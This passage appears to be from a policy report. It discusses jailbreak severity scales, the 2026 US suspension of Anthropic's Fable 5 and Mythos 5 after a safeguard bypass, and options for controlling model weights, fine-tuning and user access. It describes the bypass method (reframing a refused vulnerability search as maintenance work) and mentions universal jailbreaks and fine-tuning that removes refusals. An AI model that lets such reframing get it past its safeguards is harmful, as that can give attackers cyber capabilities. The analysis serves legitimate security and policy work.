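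The newsletter favors having a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, maintain any common scale. OWASP is already developing one, AIVSS, which covers many AI vulnerabilities besides jailbreaks and had reached version 0.8 by the summer. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias.

A different scale comes from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

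score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers with an average quality of 80%. It scores 6.95. The score would rise to 8.4 if the technique worked on all ten models and fall to just over 5 if it worked on only one.

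A technique that works on many models rates as more serious on 0DIN's scale. It could rate as less serious on the CJS scale if the scorer's baseline includes what other companies' jailbroken models can do. 0DIN's score is more useful for judging how much of the industry needs to respond, while the CJS level is meant to show what an attacker gains.

Another approach is to rate the model instead of the jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of jailbreaking a model reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got help with cyberattacks from Sol, so withstanding this test doesn't make a model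 secure. Developers can use these estimates to compare safeguards, but not to decide how urgently to deal with a particular report.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system in November. The system grades a jailbreak's capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the CJS axes. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If all six used the system, their reports would be much easier to compare, but the system would still come from a group that represents the companies whose safeguards are being rated.

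## Should a bypass of the guarded version lead to limits on the underlying model?

In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, in response to a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide, and the government withdrew its order 18 days later. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was and whether a gap in a public version's safeguards justifies limits on the underlying model.

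### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on June 9. It had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies. At least five other companies also called officials.

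Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and wouldn't describe the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account.

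The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

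Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that these were more than 100 US institutions. The letter didn't mention Fable. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

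In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. In the letter, which Alberto quotes in *Fable is Back*, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

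### The legal basis and the stated reasons

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for particular exports and takes effect immediately. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal authorities in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted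 to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users could deploy the models.

The official reason was therefore the risk of diversion to foreign intelligence services. The bypass made that risk more pressing, because officials reportedly reasoned that foreign adversaries could get past Fable's safeguards if American researchers could (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said the decision had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026).

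The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for acting. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that they had approved. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass. If these reports are right, the case is weaker evidence of how the government would respond to a bypass alone.

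Lawyers also disagreed about whether the export rules covered the models at all. Under those rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user sends requests and gets answers without receiving the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export-control bureau said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. The government could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough to make access an export, because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

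The order was also much broader than its stated purpose. It used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to impose a licence requirement for every foreign person, including users in allied countries. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, but accepts that the finding of risk "has a factual basis in public record", given the models' reported offensive abilities. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

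In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible. He argued that the government might be able to control particular dangerous answers as exports, but could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The legal dispute therefore depends partly on what Amazon found.

### What the bypass produced

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, to read Amazon's report. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual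 steps to turn its output into scripts for testing patches.

Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and says it isn't a bypass. But a model has to find a flaw to repair it, and an attacker can learn where the flaw was by reading the repair. The safeguards had also refused the same task when it was described differently, so the researchers did bypass them in the ordinary sense of the word.

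On June 12, Anthropic described the results as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In a June 30 post, it added that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then it had tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

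This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but other people can run most of those models, so a false claim would have been risky. Anthropic didn't say how often each model succeeded or how much help it had, but those details probably matter less for a task that Haiku can do than for a hard one.

The task was also easy, and if eight other models can do what Fable did, the comparison can't show how much better Fable might be on harder material. If an attacker used Amazon's technique on well-tested server software with a flaw that only a Mythos-level model could find, the technique might work just as well, or Fable's classifiers might detect the more serious work and intervene. Amazon's examples don't show which would happen. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities",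 which leaves open whether it could have.

### The added classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the answer may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders can't compare this drawback with the benefit.

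Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws in Amazon's examples, so the new block may barely hinder an attacker in those cases. The classifier helps only where Fable would have outperformed Opus 4.8, so its value depends on the harder cases that Amazon's report left open. The 99% figure also applies to only one technique. Geopolitical Monitor, which is fairly sympathetic to controls on dual-use AI, expects people to find other bypasses even if Anthropic patches this one.

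In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders spend all day on routine coding and debugging, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. The security engineer with the newly installed patch could now lose access to Fable halfway through repairing a program. Alberto worries that if every stronger model has to fall back to Opus 4.8 for sensitive work, the public will stay at that level however much the models improve.

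That prediction was too pessimistic. In September, Anthropic began letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which was much of what Amazon's researchers had used a bypass to do. Within three months of a worldwide shutdown, the company had decided that much of the behaviour that led to it was acceptable for public use.

### The barrier argument

Sacks defended the directive by arguing that Fable's guardrails separate ordinary users from the full hacking ability of Mythos. If those guardrails are the only barrier, any bypass is a reason to limit access to the model itself, regardless of what the bypass produced.

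The case for limiting the underlying model requires it to have a dangerous capability that attackers can't readily get elsewhere. The evidence for this was strong in June. Mythos 5 had been about ten times as successful as Opus 4.8 at turning Firefox crashes into working exploits. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models the same kind of threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

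This also answers part of the complaint that officials singled out Anthropic. The R Street Institute and other critics pointed out that other models could do what Fable had done for Amazon. But someone who completely bypasses Fable's safeguards gets Mythos 5, while bypassing GPT-5.5's only gives access to GPT-5.5 itself, so the same minor finding could reasonably cause more concern about Fable.

The argument also depends on the guard being the only barrier. The classifiers are nearly the only barrier, but Anthropic also reviews retained traffic, which would hinder at least a long campaign.

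The weakest premise is that a bypass of one part shows that the rest will also fail. Researchers can nearly always find some narrow bypass, whether a model's safeguards are strong or weak, so finding one should change an official's opinion very little. An invented example shows by how much. Suppose the official starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the safeguards are weak:

| Invented finding in the first week | Chance of it if safeguards are weak | Chance of it if safeguards are strong | Official's new estimate that they are weak |
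|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow bypass | 99% | 90% | 22% |
| A narrow bypass that is surprisingly simple | 99% | 30% | 45% |
| A universal bypass | 60% | 5% | 75% |

The middle row is the fairest version of the government's position. Amazon's technique was simple and took only days to find, and an official might reasonably have expected better from safeguards that Anthropic had described as its strongest ever. But the technique gave access to something in the safety margin, close to the edge of what Anthropic meant to block, and a simple bypass is less surprising there than it would be for an exploit chain.

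AISI's jailbreak was better evidence for concern than Amazon's report. Before the launch, it had already got Fable to complete parts of longer attacks, which was much closer to the dangerous capability. If the barrier argument justified the directive on June 12, it would have justified stopping the release on June 9.

Defenders of the directive can reply that officials didn't need to be sure, because a company can restore a suspended model but can't take back an exploit that someone has already obtained. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case persuasive and argues, from an export lawyer's point of view, for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. This reasoning is sensible for a few days, while experts check whether a bypass extends to anything worse. It gets weaker as they finish checking, and Anthropic's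 staff were in Washington by the first weekend.

### The uplift argument

Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't be enough to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". In its view, limits on the underlying model are justified only if a bypass exposes something attackers can't get elsewhere. The draft severity scale Anthropic published in July follows this uplift argument by rating any jailbreak with no capability gain as informational.

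If an attacker can get the same answer from Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, blocking Fable from giving it prevents very little harm. An open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made this point about Mythos-class models generally, calling them "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

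The signatories know the work well, so their opinion that defenders need these models deserves weight. But Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the letter isn't independent evidence of what the report contained. The letter's claim about Mythos-class models also went further than Anthropic's own. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, and the Firefox results support a large advantage in at least one kind of exploit work.

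The uplift argument also holds only if the demonstrated output is representative of what the bypass can elicit. Researchers who want to prove that a bypass exists often stop at an easy example, because it is quicker and safer than developing a serious exploit. A rule based only on the example would reward developers whose testers stopped early.

It also requires the alternatives to be a reasonable standard. Companies with equally weak safeguards shouldn't be able to excuse their bypasses by pointing to each other's. This premise is stronger when the alternative is an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which later became an alternative for some network attacks.

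Anthropic must also be able to fix a narrow bypass before anyone widens it. It had a new classifier within 18 days. But both models were offline for most of that time, so the episode doesn't show what attackers could have done with Amazon's technique while Anthropic worked on a fix.

### Weighing the two

The two arguments emphasise different parts of the same calculation. Suspending a model is worthwhile if

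p × H × s > C

Here p is the chance that attackers reach the dangerous capability through the bypass before the developer closes it, H is the damage they could then do, and s is the share of that damage they couldn't have done with other tools. C is the loss caused by the suspension, including attacks that defenders fail to prevent without the model. People who make the barrier argument emphasize that H is enormous, while those who make the uplift argument emphasize that s was close to zero for everything Amazon had shown.

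For example, suppose complete access to Mythos would let attackers do $20 billion of damage, half of which they couldn't do without it. If they had a 1% chance of getting that access, the suspension would prevent $100 million of expected damage, and at 10% it would prevent $1 billion. Nobody has published a good estimate of p, H or C for June 2026, so we can't use the formula to tell who was right. It does show that evidence about p would have helped most, since Amazon's report and Anthropic's comparison contained little.

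A fairly simple experiment could have helped show how much of the stronger capability the bypass unlocked. Testers could take a set of hard flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 mostly can't, and run the bypass on Fable 5. If Mythos found 60 of 100, Opus found 10, and the bypassed Fable found 12, the technique would give almost no access to the stronger capability. If Fable found 55, the guard would have failed to block that capability, even if the original demonstration was trivial. The government had the means to run such a test, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the same department that issued the order. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but no results from a comparison like this are public.

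On the public evidence, the uplift argument is the better basis for a lasting restriction, provided testers measure all the capabilities a bypass can expose, not just those someone has already used. The barrier argument can justify a short pause during that testing. It would have been a stronger reason for the shutdown if officials had told Anthropic exactly what needed testing, but Anthropic says they gave it only verbal evidence before the order.

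### Why Mythos came back first

Mythos 5 returned first, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. That order makes sense if the danger lay in anonymous use, but not if the capability was too dangerous for anyone to use. The vetted partners didn't need a bypass to get Mythos's hacking abilities, so Amazon's discovery gave them nothing. When Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them, he presumably meant the checks on who they were and how they would use the model, since he can't have meant Fable's classifiers.

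A bypass of the guarded version is a reason to doubt public access, but by itself a very weak reason to restrict vetted access. The June 12 directive restricted both. Amazon's findings in Fable could hardly justify suspending Mythos, but evidence that vetted accounts had leaked or that some partners were unsuitable could, which is why the reports about the Korean company and the China-linked group matter.

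Nationality was a poor substitute for vetting. The order cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom, Rozenshtein pointed out, might have helped to fix the bypass. Two weeks later, the June 26 letter exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. But Anthropic's international Glasswing partners still had to wait, so an organisation's nationality continued to matter.

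The order of return is only modest evidence of what officials believed. Approving access for about 100 organisations that run critical infrastructure is easier than approving a product for the whole world, and those organisations needed it more urgently. Fable may also have had to wait for its new classifier.

When the model returned on July 1, the public got the same weights behind a guard that Anthropic had strengthened against one known technique. Officials had reportedly been asking for guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build. They eventually accepted an imperfect guard and Anthropic's promises, and kept the power to restore the controls. Their decision is inconsistent with the view that any bypass justifies limits on the model itself. Sacks had taken a milder position from the start, saying that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic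 patched the bypass.

### Objections to the process

Some critics accepted that a government may need to restrict a model but objected to how this one did it. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on leading models may sometimes be warranted, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export controls. Sacks denied any connection. AI Village helped to draft the open letter, but its *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) also accepts that states have a right to regulate. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

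The harm from an unclear process goes beyond losing two models for 18 days. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Moussouris argues that other US developers now have a reason to block too much, because none of them wants to be next. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile, though it expects many companies and allies to welcome the reversal. Hospitals and banks outside the United States take a risk if they depend on a model that can become unavailable on a Friday evening.

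Members of Congress asked for the missing standards. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the US House of Representatives (2026) wrote to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations behind the order and ask whether the capability of concern was unique to Anthropic's models. On August 3, five members of the US Senate (2026) asked how the administration would distinguish "isolated jailbreaks, remediable vulnerabilities, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk". Without such criteria, a developer that learns of a narrow bypass can't tell whether to expect a request for a patch or an order to withdraw the model. It may also be less willing to invite a business partner to look for other bypasses.

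## Where should access be controlled: the weights, the fine-tuning or the user?

A developer or regulator can try to limit a dual-use capability when the developer decides whether to publish the weights, when someone asks to fine-tune the model, or when someone asks to use it. The June directive could take Fable 5 away from everyone because the weights had never left servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. No government could do that to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone may already have a copy.

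### What each control can enforce

| Point of control | What it can enforce | Who bears the burden | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the weights | Whether outsiders ever hold a copy, and nothing after that | If the developer withholds them: researchers, small companies, and countries with few data centres | The developer can publish later but can't take published weights back |
| Permission to fine-tune | Which models customers may change, with what data, and whether the result goes into service | Customers with specialised needs, and the provider that has to screen each job | The provider can withdraw a fine-tuned model or close the service |
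| Verification of users | Who gets which capabilities, and who loses them after misuse | Every applicant, but especially individuals, small firms and foreigners | The provider can close an account but can't take back its answers |

The decision about the weights matters most because the other two controls work only on a model that the developer hosts. If a developer publishes the weights and then finds a serious danger, it has no remedy. A developer that is unsure whether a model is safe to publish therefore has good reason to wait, even though waiting six months and finding no danger would mean losing six months of benefits. But those benefits may include defence. Hugging Face, for example, investigated its July break-in with an open-weight model after a hosted one refused to help.

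Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a provider can detect and revoke an attack made through its fine-tuning service. Revoking is simple, but detection is much less certain, since the best-equipped auditor that Egler and colleagues tested missed almost half of the attacks. OpenAI's decision to close its service solves that problem for its own models, but it also takes fine-tuning away from customers such as the engineer's employer.

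User verification is the most precise control because it lets a provider give the engineer with the newly installed patch access that it denies a thief, as the trusted access programmes try to do. Toh and Jain propose that regulators run a three-tier system of this kind for the whole industry. Models for learning would be open to anyone, research models would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, whose weights would stay private.

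Their scheme rates a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then assigns the highest tier that any of these ratings gives. This is cautious, but it would probably take Fable 5 away from the public, because a harmless purpose can't lower the tier set by a model's capability. That would be a large loss if the safeguards work, since most Fable users never ask about anything dangerous.

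### What the US government concluded in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, studied open weights in 2024. Its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out three options: restrict publication, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness.

Restriction could mean export controls, licences, a ban on publishing certain weights, or a staged release in which access widens as the developer learns more. Supporters told the agency that restriction could slow rival countries and make biological weapons harder to design. Opponents said it would hold back research, including safety research, and push investment abroad. Some also argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech. The agency noted that if other countries kept publishing comparable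 models, the risks would remain whatever the United States did.

According to Toh and Jain, the report concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions but that the government should build the capacity to monitor models and act if necessary.

That conclusion was reasonable in 2024, but K3.1 Pro's results in AISI's tests have since supplied part of the missing evidence. K3.1 Pro has also made the problem of other countries more serious, because it comes from a Chinese company. An American ban on publishing such models would bind American developers but leave K3.1 Pro online. The United States could still keep a capability scarce on its own by restricting weights, but only if no open-weight model already had it, and only until a foreign developer caught up.

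### Release according to tested risk

Access can be decided model by model, although people often argue about whether AI in general should be open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times as large as others. It proposes letting developers publish a model when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable, and limiting access otherwise.

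This approach is attractive because it would leave most open-weight models unrestricted. A small model adapted for a minority language would pass easily, and the dispute would narrow to the few models with serious dual-use capabilities. But the approach needs a shared standard. As Özcan and colleagues note, one company can decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after very little testing. Licence terms don't make up for the lack of a standard. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

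The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, proposes a common method. It was written by staff at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It recommends that developers set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because hosted models have other safeguards that reduce some of the risk. It also recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do through fine-tuning.

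Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The last factor can change while the model stays the same. For example, publishing a model becomes less dangerous once software companies have fixed the flaws it is good at finding.

The framework then sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
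|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra measures | Release in stages, or give access only to vetted researchers or for approved purposes |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess |

The framework's example of staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. In August 2026, Z.AI said that vetted security partners would test the model in controlled settings first. Wider access came later, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Z.AI could have stopped at any stage before the last. Once the weights were public, the model was as hard to recall as any other open-weight model, so the lasting benefits of staging were what the testers had found and what defenders had fixed by then.

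The framework's weakness is that it leaves so much to the developer's judgement. It recommends a "holistic judgment" and gives no score or waiting period to separate yellow from green, and a company that wants to publish has a reason to choose green. Z.AI is such a company, but it also helped write the framework, which shows that at least one major open-weight developer accepts that some models should stay unpublished.

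The framework's comparison with closed models creates another difficulty, because closed models keep improving. Under the framework, an open-weight model should get the most intensive testing if it exceeds the best closed models, and much less if it is well below them. A model that matches last year's best closed model may now count as well below the best, even though it can do as much damage as that model could, apart from whatever defenders have fixed since.

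Comparisons with earlier open-weight models can mislead too. Suppose that each of ten successive releases is 5% more capable than the one before. Each step looks small, but the tenth release is 63% more capable than the model that preceded the first. Because small increases add up, the framework instructs developers to review the trend periodically. It doesn't specify who should stop when the total becomes too high, and each of several competing companies can reasonably say that its own step was small.

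Once the weights are public, the framework relies on the sites that host them to control access. A platform such as Hugging Face could remove versions with no safeguards or check the identity of people who download a risky model. These measures might stop casual misusers but would do little about copies that people share elsewhere. According to the framework, restrictions on an original model also often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

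### The case against restricting weights

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that fine-tuning is the main vulnerability, and that governments would leave it unaddressed if they restricted the publication of weights but not fine-tuning. Hosted models are also vulnerable to fine-tuning, as the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed.

He also expects restrictions to move the risk elsewhere. People who can't get a model legally may turn to unapproved tools or foreign providers, and Western regulators would then see less of what they do. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that the burden would fall very unevenly. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that customers can rent), and 30 of them offer the graphics processors that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance.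 For most other countries, open weights are one of the few ways to run a capable model without sending their data abroad.

His strongest argument is about inequality. A hospital in a country with strict privacy laws and no large data centres may have no good substitute for a model it can run itself. Tiered release partly solves this, since many hospital tasks don't require a model that can write exploits.

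The argument about fine-tuning is weaker. It held for hosted models in 2023, and it is a good reason to control fine-tuning as well as weights. But a company that hosts a model can limit or close its fine-tuning service, and nobody can do that for open weights.

The evidence on displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not what happens when a developer withholds weights, which are much easier to keep secret than chips that are already on sale. Displacement also matters less if people end up with a weaker model, because the restriction has still reduced what they can do.

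### Rules for people who modify a model

If a developer publishes its model's weights, lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for the versions other people make. The European Union and California do this differently, but both use computing power, measured in arithmetic operations, as a criterion.

The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the guidelines use computing power as an indicator of this. The modifier counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, fixed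 thresholds apply instead.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same fraction and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, their duties cover only the modification. The guidelines aren't binding, but according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

An invented model shows how high the threshold is. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the training at six operations per parameter per token:

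6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

A third of that is 10²⁵. Other people then modify the model, and the same rule gives the size of each job:

| Invented modification | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small set of examples that removes refusals | 100,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | About 83 million times smaller |
| The employer's report writer | 5 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | About 1.7 million times smaller |
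| An attempt to restore filtered biology | 300 million | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | About 28,000 times smaller |
| Long retraining on harmless legal texts | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times larger |

Only the harmless legal model crosses the threshold. The person who deliberately removed the refusals falls far below it, and so does the employer, which may have weakened them by accident. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, and on this point he is clearly right.

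In principle, the Commission could argue that a tiny fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, since computing power is only an indicator. But in its public guidance, the Commission tells modifiers that the test is the one-third compute threshold. A small company that relied on that guidance would have good reason to complain if the Commission then applied a different test.

Gomes prefers to build controls into AI chips that would record training runs and limit the size of unverified ones. This could help with very large training runs, but a limit low enough to catch the first job in the table would also catch an enormous number of student projects and ordinary business uses. Gomes accepts that older chips without the controls would remain in use for some time.

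California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would therefore be covered, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone. An August 2026 summary in the National Law Review gives the same threshold and adds that a state department must review the definitions every year.

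Counting pretraining and fine-tuning together stops a developer from avoiding the law by moving work from the first stage to the second. The effect on outsiders who fine-tune someone else's model is less clear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law applies to anyone who "trained or initiated the training of" a frontier model. If an outsider fine-tunes a model that is already over the threshold, the result is also over it, but a court might not agree that the outsider trained a frontier model. For most people the question matters little in practice, because the heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

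An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with outsiders more directly. According to the California Assembly's analysis, it would have treated a fine-tuned version as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The small fine-tuning jobs in the table fall below both this threshold and the EU's.

Both current systems are better suited to variants that a developer makes of its own model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says that under the EU guidelines, any later changes the original provider makes to its model, including specialised fine-tuning, count as part of the same model. GPT-5.4-Cyber would therefore count as part of GPT-5.4, and OpenAI couldn't avoid its duties by calling it a small modification.

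### Who should answer for a small fine-tune?

A practical reason for regulators to exempt small modifications is that no agency could inspect every modified model, and most are harmless. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

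The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its capability as well as to its safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite research on improvements made after the original training, such as fine-tuning or giving a model better tools. Most of these improvements raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did.

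They say governments could regulate the people who modify models, require the original developers to reduce the risk from modifications, or rely on guidance and existing liability law. For the first option, they suggest that a rule could cover anyone with reason to believe that their changes are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Such a rule would cover a person who removes refusals on purpose, but not the engineer's employer, which has no idea that its harmless reports weakened anything. An anonymous uploader would probably ignore the rule.

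Williams and colleagues conclude that duties on the original developers will be necessary and that duties on modifiers may be justified in some cases. Putting the original developers first seems right because there are few of them, regulators know who they are, and they can act before anyone else has the model. For a hosted model, the duty might be to limit what customers can fine-tune and to test the results. For open weights, the duty applies mainly to the decision whether to publish them.

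Better evidence of harm would strengthen the case for stricter rules. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete damage. They think this may be because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. It asks for government access to powerful models before others get them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the order encourages this but doesn't require it, and expressly states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers who take part would give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

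According to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, the order gave agencies 60 days to develop tests of advanced cyber capabilities and to decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also created a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and repair software flaws, and directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

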